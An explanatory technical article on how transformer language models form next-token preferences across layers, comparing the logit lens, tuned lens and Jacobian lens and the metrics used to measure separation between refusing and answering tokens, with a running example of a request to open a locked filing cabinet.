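# How decisions emerge across the layers of large language models, as measured by token probabilities

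## How a language model turns layers of computation into token probabilities

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. Most chat assistants use a decoder-only transformer, in which the computation at each point in the text cannot use any later text. A typical model has several dozen layers. Each layer revises a set of numbers, and the model converts those numbers into probabilities only after the last layer. Researchers have tried to read the numbers at earlier layers to see where a model begins to favour one behaviour over another, such as answering or refusing, or keeping to a topic or leaving it. What these readings can show depends on how the model works and how one defines a decision.

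For example, a user asks a chat model how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key. The model either answers, perhaps starting with "Sure" or "To", or declines, perhaps starting with "Sorry".

### From a prompt to a probability

Before the model processes a request, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Tokenizers differ from model to model, and an ordinary word can break into several tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's tokenizer, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). In a chat, the surrounding software also adds markers to the request, and the last one marks the start of the model's turn.

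The model then looks up each token's row in a large table, the embedding matrix. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers, with 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The prompt is now a sequence of vectors, one for each text position.

From here on, every layer reads the vector at each position and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the name residual stream for this running vector and described it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to one another through it. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. If $h_\ell$ stands for the vector at one position after layer $\ell$,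 the update is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attn}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{ffn}}$$

The two additions come from the two parts of a layer, attention and the feed-forward network.

Attention moves information between positions. A layer contains many attention heads working side by side, and each head computes, for position $i$, a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, h_j$$

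The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. The head computes them by comparing the vector at position $i$ with the vector at each position $j$, so they change with the text. The matrix $W_{OV}$, which is fixed after training, determines what the head copies from a position and in what form. In the filing-cabinet prompt, the final marker enters the model with no information about locks or keys, and only attention can bring the contents of the request to that position. Since no position can draw on later ones, only the last position has access to the whole prompt.

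The feed-forward network processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function $g$, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original size: $\Delta^{\text{ffn}} = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}\, h)$. The intermediate vector typically has about four times as many numbers as the residual stream.

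Before each of these parts reads the stream, and once more after the last layer, modern models apply a normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a range that makes training stable. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the classic version, LayerNorm, as

$$\text{LN}(h) = \frac{h - \mu(h)}{\sigma(h)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

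Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Many current models use RMSNorm, a variant that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Both methods remove the vector's overall length and keep its direction, so an addition of a given size has less effect once the residual stream has grown long.

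The last step is the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. Multiplying the normalised final vector by a row gives that token's score, its logit: $z_t = u_t \cdot \text{LN}(h_L)$, where $L$ is the number of layers. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the full list into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s}}$$

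Suppose only three tokens were possible after the filing-cabinet prompt, with logits of 2 for "Sorry", 1 for "Sure" and 0 for "To". Their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$, the natural logarithm of $p_a/p_b$ equals $z_a - z_b$. A single token's probability, however, depends on the logits of every token in the vocabulary, so it can fall when another token's logit rises, even if its own stays the same.

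A selection rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, or to a sharpened or flattened version of them. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred runs.

### Why the middle of the stack looks readable

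The final vector is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers added to it. The final logits can therefore also be split into contributions, one from each attention head and each feed-forward network, as Ferrando and colleagues explain. For example, an attention head in layer 12 might raise the logit of "Sorry" and a feed-forward network in layer 25 might lower it again. The final normalisation complicates this split because its divisor depends on the whole vector. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models answer questions or abstain, uses the usual remedy of holding that divisor at its value from the unaltered run.

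The vector after layer 15 is then a partial sum with the same number of entries as the final one. A researcher can therefore apply the final normalisation and the unembedding to it and see which tokens rank highest. This method is called the logit lens, and the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*. *interpreting GPT* also gave two reasons to expect meaningful results. First, each layer only adds to its input, so it is easy for training to leave the vector's coordinate system unchanged. Second, the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones, so the vector should approach its final form gradually.

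Neither reason guarantees that an early reading is meaningful. The same post acknowledges that a model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotate its vectors at every layer, which would make the early reading gibberish. Much of the information in the residual stream also has no direct bearing on the next token. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding interacts mostly with a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free to carry information between layers. At layer 15, those dimensions could encode the fact that the user wants to get past a lock, which would strongly affect later layers but barely change the score of "Sorry" at that point. A token may also rank highest at layer 10 and then lose its place because of what later layers add.

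Some recent architectures depart from the plain sum. Hyper-Connections, which *Loopback Transformer* (2026) describes alongside ordinary residual addition, give each token several residual streams, and learned weights control how the layers read, mix and update them. Some frontier language models already use such designs, according to *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026). *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not extend naturally to several. With these models, researchers must first decide which vector to read at a given layer.

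### Four senses of "decision"

When people say that a model "decided" to refuse, the word can refer to at least four things inside the model. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sums up part of the difficulty as "commitment is not a token". The final text shows what the model produced, but not when that outcome became the favoured one.

A lens is any method that converts an intermediate vector into token scores. A model has a *readable preference* at a layer if some lens ranks the words of one option above those of the other. For example, if a lens applied at layer 12 ranks "Sorry" above "Sure" and "To", the model has a readable preference for declining at that layer. A different lens applied to the same vector might give a different ranking, so the claim is relative to the lens used.

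A *settled preference* is a readable preference that no later layer reverses. Suppose that in a 32-layer model "Sorry" leads from layer 12 to layer 17, "Sure" leads from 18 to 23, and "Sorry" leads again from 24 to the end. The preference for declining became readable at layer 12 and settled at layer 24. Identifying the settling point requires readings from every layer, and it describes only those readings. With a slightly different prompt, the last eight layers might have reversed the lead.

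*Causal commitment* is a stronger notion, and establishing it requires an intervention. A state carries a causal commitment to declining if copying it into another run makes that run decline too. To test this with activation patching, one could copy the vector at some layer of the filing-cabinet run into the corresponding place while the model processes a request it normally answers, such as how to open a stuck jar. The test is more informative in lower layers. In the top layer, copying the final vector trivially copies the next-token probabilities, because only the normalisation and the unembedding come after it.

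Readable preference and causal commitment can each occur without the other. If the user had written "Sorry to bother you" before asking about the cabinet, the word "Sorry" might score well in the middle layers only because it appears in the prompt. Copying the vector from one of those layers into the jar run could then leave the answer about jars unchanged. Conversely, copying the vector at layer 10 might be enough to make the jar run decline even though no lens yet shows a refusing word near the top, because the vector carries some property of the request that later layers turn into a refusal.

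The *emitted choice* is the one the user sees. With the illustrative probabilities above, about one sampled reply in three would open with "Sure" or "To", even though "Sorry" is the most probable token every time and the computation before sampling is identical. Two users can therefore get different replies to the same prompt even when the model's internal decision is the same. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, calls it selection misattribution when an observer takes a sampled output as proof that the model favoured it. The opening word also may not reveal the choice, because "I" can begin either "I can help with that" or "I can't help with that".

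Asking the model afterwards does not solve this problem. Shkolnikov gives the example of a game in which the model must secretly pick a number from 1 to 10 and reply only that it has done so. If every step up to the final question is deterministic, the state before that question is the same each time the game is played. But the reported number can still vary if the last answer is sampled, so no particular number can have been fixed beforehand. The same applies when a model says it decided to refuse before it began to write, because the question is now part of the text and the explanation comes from a new state.

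### Depth and text position

All of the layer numbers so far refer to the last position in the prompt during a single run. A whole conversation is better thought of as a grid, with layers (depth) along one side and text positions (time) along the other. Positions represent time in the sense that, during a reply, each new position exists only after the model has emitted the token before it.

In this grid, what a layer computes at one position is available at later positions only to the layers above it (*Full-bandwidth transformer*, 2026). *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) identifies the emitted token as the only information that passes from the top of the stack back to the bottom. Suppose that in the filing-cabinet run, declining becomes more likely than complying only in the last few layers. The lower layers at the next position have no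 access to that late result, but they do receive the token that was drawn. Every layer then works on a text that has already started to decline if the token was "Sorry", or to comply if it was "Sure". A small difference in probability, or chance in the draw, can therefore lead to a reply that consistently declines or consistently complies.

For this reason Nguyen and colleagues measure at the last position of the prompt, before any generated token can steer the reply. Zhang and colleagues also look for a settled preference, but they track how it settles over the text rather than over the layers. In their tasks the model writes several lines before it answers yes or no, and at each point in the text they compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as continuations. They place commitment at the earliest position from which the eventual answer leads by a set margin and is not overtaken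 before it appears.

Measuring along the wrong axis can make a decision seem absent. If the model opens its reply about the cabinet with two sentences on how such locks work and then declines to go further, the probabilities at the last position of the prompt may reflect only different ways of starting a sentence about locks. The lean towards declining might first become readable thirty tokens later, and it would develop across the layers of that later run. A change of topic halfway through an answer can be even harder to detect at the end of the prompt, since the prompt may contain no sign of it.

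A trace of token probabilities across the layers most directly shows which tokens the model prefers at one position. Suppose a trace shows that declining to answer becomes more probable than answering at layer 24. That layer may be where the model's behaviour became fixed, or it may be where a preference that was fixed earlier, or could still be reversed, first became readable as words.

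## Reading token probabilities at intermediate layers

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all turn a layer's residual-stream vector into token probabilities with the same formula:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The normalisation and the unembedding $W_U$ come from the model. The matrix $M_\ell$ and the constant vector $b_\ell$ translate the vector at layer $\ell$ into the form that the final step takes as input. The lenses differ only in how they obtain $M_\ell$ and $b_\ell$.

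A toy example shows why a translation might be necessary. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the unembedding takes the first as the score for "Sorry" and the second as the score for "Sure". Suppose also that the middle layers store the two in the opposite order and a late layer swaps them. For the filing-cabinet request, the vector after layer 15 might be (0, 2). The late layer turns it into (2, 0), and the model declines. Applying the unembedding directly at layer 15, ignoring normalisation, gives "Sure" a probability of 0.88, even though the model goes on to decline. Using a matrix to swap the two numbers before the unembedding gives "Sorry" that probability instead.

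### The logit lens

The logit lens leaves out the translation. With $M_\ell$ as the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ as zero, the formula reduces to

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The method needs no training and very little computation.

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, as the model processed part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The top-ranked tokens in the very early layers were sometimes nonsense. The next layers produced guesses of roughly the right kind, such as words of the right part of speech, and later layers refined them. After "an aut", for instance, an early guess was "oreceptor", which later changed to "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early guess was "million" and the final guess was a comma, although the abstract continues with "billion". By the middle layers, the model's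 final top guess was usually already among the leading candidates, if not yet ranked first.

The readings almost never resembled the input. After a single layer, the distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input token, whereas nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from input to output. According to a later addition to the post, however, the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands in a vocabulary of about 50,000, so some trace of it remained.

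In one example from the post, the text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. The model must have kept a record of the first "plasma" somewhere in order to copy it. The logit-lens readings do not show whether that record reached the last position late or arrived earlier in a form that the unembedding does not pick up.

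The method also works much better on some models than on others. Nora Belrose and colleagues examined its weaknesses in 2023. According to the summary of their results in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), logit-lens readings favour certain tokens, are unreliable in early layers, and fail entirely on two families of open models, BLOOM and OPT. If a logit lens shows no early preference in a model where nobody has checked that the method works, the preference may be absent or the lens may not suit the model.

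Even a reading that makes sense can be hard to interpret. Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop in which philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B. One student had the model continue a list of pairs that ran from "man: woman" to "actor: actress" and ended with "pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly at several intermediate layers, but the top token at the final layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The readings do not show that "steward" played any part in producing "co", so they are not enough to conclude that the model considered a stereotype and rejected it. The student was unsure what general conclusion to draw.

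### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens to correct for differences in how layers store information. It adds a trained affine map, a matrix plus a constant vector, to each layer. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the map as

$$\tilde h_\ell = (I + A_\ell)\,h_\ell + b_\ell, \qquad p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(\tilde h_\ell))$$

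If $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are zero, this is the logit lens.

To train the map, one runs the model over ordinary text and records two things at every position: the vector at layer $\ell$ and the model's final distribution $p_L$. The lens produces its own distribution $p_\ell$ from the vector, and training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring $p_\ell$ closer to $p_L$. The model's own weights stay fixed. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

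$$D_{KL}(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell) = \sum_t p_L(t)\,\ln\frac{p_L(t)}{p_\ell(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the model's final probabilities are 0.67 for "Sorry", 0.24 for "Sure" and 0.09 for "To", and the lens gives each word one third. The divergence is then about 0.27, and training would change the map to reduce it. In the two-number example, training on enough text would produce the matrix that swaps the numbers.

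For a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, the map $A_\ell$ has almost 17 million entries at each layer. Lombardo and colleagues trained such lenses on a corpus of 226 million tokens. Training took a few hours for models with one billion parameters and about four days for models with 32 billion.

The main weakness of the tuned lens is that it is trained to use anything in the vector that helps predict the final output, whether or not the model itself later uses that information.

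### How much the choice of lens matters

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) compares the two lenses at each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, on 204,800 tokens of encyclopaedic text. Accuracy is how often the top-ranked token was the one that came next in the text, so even the last layer reaches only 39%.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
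| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The two columns match at layer 11 because it is the final layer and its output needs no translation. At lower layers, the tuned lens is more accurate by up to 8 percentage points. With both lenses, accuracy rises slowly in the lower layers and faster from about layer 7, so the general shape does not depend on the choice of lens. But the choice does affect the layer at which accuracy passes a given threshold. Accuracy first exceeds 10% at layer 2 with the tuned lens and at layer 6 with the logit lens, a difference of a third of the model's depth.

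Balogh also reports the layer at which the correct next token first became the top prediction under the tuned lens. For 53% of tokens, this never happened. The correct token was the top prediction at some layer for the other 47%, but at the last layer for only 39%, so in about 8% of cases it ranked first and then lost that rank. Later layers may have overturned the model's correct prediction in these cases, or the lens may have produced a correct prediction that the model itself never made.

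The gap between the logit lens and the tuned lens is much wider in larger and newer models. Lombardo and colleagues used the tuned-lens method to train what they call representation lenses on eight models from two open families, Qwen2.5 and OLMo2. They then measured how often the top-ranked token at each layer matched the model's final prediction. At layer 1, the representation lens matched at 28% to 33% of positions according to the paper's results section, though the introduction gives about 20% for two of the largest models. The logit lens matched at about 1% of positions over roughly the first fifth of the layers. Over the next three fifths it reached only 3% to 10%, while the representation lens rose to about 56%. The logit lens caught up only in the last fifth, where it reached 30% to 50%.

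Lombardo and colleagues conclude that information about the next token is present from the start, but in superposition, with many features occupying overlapping directions in the residual stream, so the unembedding cannot separate them. At layer 1, the model's final prediction was among the top five tokens about twice as often as it was first, which is consistent with their description of later layers narrowing a set of candidates. In the last phase, the layers' additions to the stream grow up to ten times larger and concentrate on a few directions. On this account, those additions convert the winning candidate into a form the unembedding can decode.

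The early success may simply reflect that some tokens are easy to predict from the current token alone. After one layer, the vector still consists largely of the current token's identity, and a trained map can learn from millions of examples that "United" often leads to "States". A lens could then recover many final tokens at layer 1 before the model has done much with the context. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation rests on correlations and that they made no causal interventions. Their results show that a linear map can often predict the final token from layer 1, but not that the model has formed a preference by then.

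### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is instead based on how the model's later output would change if the vector at this layer changed slightly. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in number $i$ of the final vector per unit of change in number $j$ of the intermediate vector, for a very small change. In the two-number example, changing the second number at layer 15 changes the first number of the final vector by the same amount, and changing the first changes the second, so the Jacobian is the matrix that swaps them. Differentiating the model gives the Jacobian without any training.

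In a real model these derivatives depend on the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average them:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Here $t$ is the position of the vector under study, and $t'$ runs over that position and all later ones. Averaging over positions and prompts gives one fixed matrix per layer. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity.

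The calculation runs the model on a prompt and stores the vectors at every layer. It then uses backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives in neural networks, to find how each number in the final vector depends on every earlier vector. Each number requires its own backward pass, so a model with 4,096 numbers per vector needs 4,096 passes for each prompt, though they can run in batches. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but in their tests 10 prompts were enough for the lens to outperform the other two. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model used in most of their experiments, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise.

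Other researchers can fit the lens to any open model. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) fitted it on 1,000 short sequences from Wikipedia-based text. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, used ready-made Jacobian lenses to study how four open models switch categories while listing animals.

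Each token $t$ in the vocabulary has its own direction, the J-lens vector $v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), $u_t$ is the token's row of the unembedding with the linear part of the final normalisation folded in. The token's score is $v_t \cdot h_\ell$, up to a scaling factor.

A high score for "Sorry" under the Jacobian lens means that the vector contains something that, on average across many contexts, makes the model more likely to output "Sorry" at this position or a later one. Unlike a word with a high probability under the tuned lens, "Sorry" need not be a likely next token. When Gurnee and colleagues compared each lens with the model's actual next-token distribution, the Jacobian lens matched it worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens. They consider this an advantage because they want to see intermediate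 steps rather than early predictions of the output. The three lenses therefore do not estimate the same quantity when used to compare "Sorry" with "Sure" at the end of a prompt.

### J-space

Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of all vectors formed by adding a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the residual stream. Later papers use the term more loosely. Leckie and colleagues, for example, take it to mean the 25 tokens with the strongest J-lens scores.

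Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of depth, from 0 to 100. In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they show words for concepts the model is working with, many of which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. In the last few layers, they show the predicted next token instead. Gurnee and colleagues compare the middle band to the global workspace in theories of human consciousness, a shared store of information that many separate processes can use.

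Gurnee and colleagues located this band using statistics from the lens itself, so its boundaries could be an artefact of the method. One of their experiments avoids this problem for the lower boundary because it doesn't use a lens. They fed the model blends of the embeddings for two country names, in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". At each layer, they measured where the resulting vector lay between the vectors for the two unblended names. In the early layers, its position changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. Something in the model itself does therefore seem to change at that depth.

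### Tests of the Jacobian lens

To test how well lenses reveal intermediate steps, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts in which those steps are known. Each prompt requires the model to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept more reliably than the other lenses on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. The tuned lens performed worst and recovered almost nothing on two sets.

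The lenses gave different readings for one question, which the model answers with "red" after the intermediate step "Mars". From lower to higher layers, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but produced meaningless fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. A researcher using only the tuned lens would conclude that the model had its answer at layer 38, but the other readings suggest that it had not yet identified the planet.

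They also tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers. Replacing only the vector's component along "spider" with an equal component along "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 such prompts, these replacements produced the answer that fit the new word in 70% of cases for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Replacements along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often.

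In another experiment, the prompt gave the model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch. J-lens readings at the end of the prompt included "repeat" and "continuation" after a happy outcome, and "switch" and "change" after a sad one. Although the prompt named both strategies, only the appropriate one appeared strongly. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "repeat" and "switch" components between the two prompts, the model's choice reversed in both directions.

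A word can also appear in the readings without affecting what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, even though "Spanish" had appeared in the readings about equally often in both tasks.

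The model can evidently also use information that the J-lens does not show. In passages with a fixed line width, it broke lines at roughly the right place, which requires some measure of how long each line is. Yet number words appeared in the J-lens readings only when a question required the count, for example when the model had to report it.

Gurnee and colleagues list further limits of the J-lens. Each of its vectors corresponds to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no one-token name may not appear at all. They do not know why some readings in the middle layers make no sense to people. They also do not know whether the early layers really contain nothing that the model could put into words, or whether the averaged derivatives fail that far from the output.

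Anthropic published invited commentary on the paper from outside experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose workspace model inspired much of the work. Tests on other models matter more for judging the lens as a measuring instrument. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the Jacobian and logit lenses on Minerva-7B, looking for prompts where the model suppresses a word that a lens can still detect. The Jacobian lens found more such prompts at every depth, but the margins were small, at 14 against 12 in the first third of the network and at most 25 against 21 further up. Gurnee and colleagues likewise say in the original paper that the logit lens is very useful in practice and captures much of the same content. The case for the Jacobian lens is strongest in the lower middle layers, and a study of the upper layers may gain little from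 it.

### Two ways for a reading to mislead

Suppose that in the filing-cabinet run, a logit lens shows no refusing word until layer 24, but a tuned lens shows one from layer 8. The lean towards declining may already exist at layer 8 in a form that the unembedding cannot decode, in which case the tuned lens is right. Alternatively, layer 8 may contain only the information that the request concerns a lock. If the tuned lens's training text included many such requests that the model refused, the lens will have learned to map "lock" to "Sorry", and it will show a refusal that the model has not yet computed.

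Both explanations fit the same readings. But if layer 8 represents only the topic, later layers still have to determine the response, and a detail such as the user's mention of a lost key could change it.

The Jacobian lens avoids some of these shortcuts. Suppose the requests that the model refuses tend to end in a question mark, but no later layer uses the question mark to produce the response. A tuned lens can still use it to predict "Sorry". The Jacobian lens gives it no weight, because a small change to that part of the vector doesn't affect the output. But the shortcut through "lock" can remain. If later layers turn information about locks into refusals on average, the averaged derivatives will also connect the two, and the lens may raise the score of "Sorry" somewhat before those layers have run.

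### Which checks help

Researchers usually test a trained lens on text that was not in its training data. Lombardo and colleagues did this with 16 million tokens and found no sign of overfitting. That rules out memorisation, but the lens could still be relying on a genuine regularity, such as a link between locks and refusals, which also holds in new text. A more demanding test would use prompts that contain the cue but don't lead to a refusal, such as questions about locks that the model answers, perhaps from a locksmithing course. If the tuned lens still shows "Sorry" at layer 8 for these, its early readings reflect the topic and not the model's response.

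Random-label controls measure how much the lens can learn by itself. One version retrains the lens after pairing each vector with the final distribution from another, randomly chosen position. The vectors then carry no information about their targets, so the lens can learn only the average distribution, which favours common tokens. The real lens must be more accurate than this baseline. Another version assigns each input word an arbitrary but fixed label and trains the same kind of map to predict it. The model was not trained to compute these labels, so if the map learns them almost as well as real next tokens, its success with real tokens is weak evidence about the model.

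A simpler check is to remove the tuned lens's constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt, and see how much of the lens's advantage remains. When Gurnee and colleagues did this for the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens became almost indistinguishable from the logit lens, so its better predictions in those layers came from the constant. The constant cannot fully explain the results of Lombardo and colleagues, because no single token is common enough in ordinary text for a constant guess to be right 28% of the time. Their lenses must also draw on the vectors, but the only information they need from the vectors might be the current token's identity. Comparing the lenses with a predictor that receives only that token would show how much the model's processing adds.

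Agreement between lenses is informative only in some layers. In the last few layers of Sonnet 4.5, all three lenses necessarily gave the same readings because their formulas converge there. In the first third, no two lenses agreed. Between about layers 62 and 92, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens moved closer together, while the tuned lens continued to show the eventual output. Agreement between the logit and Jacobian lenses in this range is somewhat informative because neither is trained to predict the output. If both rank "Sorry" above "Sure" there, lens training is unlikely to explain the preference. However, both use the model's unembedding, so both can miss a tendency to decline that the model stores in a form no single token can name.

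## Measuring the separation between two sets of tokens

A model can begin a refusal or an answer with many words besides "Sorry" or "Sure". Researchers therefore usually compare two sets of tokens, one for each option. The separation is the difference between the two sets' scores at one layer and text position. Researchers can calculate it in several ways, and the same change of preference can appear at quite different layers depending on the method.

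### The formulas

Let $A$ be a set of tokens that open a refusal and $B$ a set that open an answer. At layer $\ell$, a lens gives each token $t$ a logit $z_\ell(t)$ and a probability $p_\ell(t)$. The probability mass of $A$ is the sum

$$P_\ell(A) = \sum_{t \in A} p_\ell(t)$$

Adding the probabilities matters when an option has several wordings. Suppose a lens gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.30, "Unfortunately" 0.25 and "Sure" 0.35. "Sure" is the most probable token, but the two tokens for declining have a higher total, 0.55. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Wordings such as "computer" and "PC" split the probability of one idea, so another answer with a single wording can rank first.

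The simplest measure of separation is the probability gap, $P_\ell(A) - P_\ell(B)$, which lies between −1 and 1. Its size is limited by the combined probability of the two sets. If that is only 1%, the gap cannot exceed 0.01, even if the lens assigns one set a much higher probability than the other.

The log-odds remove this dependence:

$$S_\ell = \ln P_\ell(A) - \ln P_\ell(B) = \ln \sum_{t \in A} e^{z_\ell(t)} - \ln \sum_{t \in B} e^{z_\ell(t)}$$

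The second form holds because the softmax denominator cancels, as it does for two single tokens. This leaves the log-sum-exp of each set's logits, which is close to the set's highest logit when that logit is much larger than the others. Log-odds of 0 mean the sets are equally probable, and log-odds of 1 mean $A$ is about 2.7 times as probable as $B$.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026) call this formula the Refusal Evidence Score in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. They use eight tokens in each set and the logit lens as the readout. To measure how much attention and the feed-forward network in each layer change the score, they calculate it just before and just after each one adds its output to the residual stream. These changes add up to the total change from the first layer to the last, so they show which layers contribute most.

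Log-odds also have weaknesses, since they can be large when both sets are very improbable, and they grow when the lens's whole distribution becomes sharper. If each set had one token and every logit doubled from one layer to the next, the log-odds would double too, even though the ranking of the tokens had not changed.

Some studies compare average logits instead:

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} z_\ell(t) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} z_\ell(t)$$

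The softmax denominator cancels here too, but the mean gives every token equal weight, however improbable. Suppose a set contains only "Sorry", with a logit of 10, and a researcher adds the rare form "SORRY", with a logit of 0. The mean falls to 5, while the log-sum-exp stays at about 10. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park et al., 2026) limits this effect by averaging only the ten highest scores in each of its two lists. The paper tracks the resulting margin through the text of a reply rather than across layers, but the same calculation works at any layer.

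A rank-based score uses only the order of the tokens' logits. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) rank the four option letters of multiple-choice questions by logit at each layer, then average the rank of the eventual answer over many questions. An average of 1 means that the answer always ranks first, and random ordering would give 2.5. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their ranks, which helps when comparing layers or lenses. But a logit lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 5, so tiny fluctuations between two nearly equal options can look like changes in the model's decision.

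### How the choice of scale can create a sudden decision

The following numbers are invented. Each set has one token, and the last logit in each row is the log-sum-exp of the logits of all tokens outside the two sets.

| Layer | Logits of A, B and the rest | P(A) | P(B) | Probability gap | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1, 0, 9 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| 16 | 4, 2, 8 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 2 |
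| 24 | 10, 7, 6 | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.89 | 3 |

At layer 8, for example, $e^1$, $e^0$ and $e^9$ are about 2.7, 1 and 8,103. Dividing the first two by the total of 8,107 gives the two probabilities.

The log-odds rise by the same amount in each interval, but a plot of the probability gap looks flat until after layer 16 and then rises sharply, as if the model had abruptly decided in favour of $A$. The two measures differ because the rest of the vocabulary holds more than 99.9% of the probability at layer 8 and less than 2% at layer 24. If $A$ and $B$ were the only tokens, the same log-odds would give gaps of 0.46, 0.76 and 0.91, with no late jump.

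The gap shows at which layers the lens would predict $A$ as the next token, and the log-odds show which of the two options is more probable and by what factor. The jump in the gap is therefore not evidence that the model began to prefer $A$ over $B$ only after layer 16.

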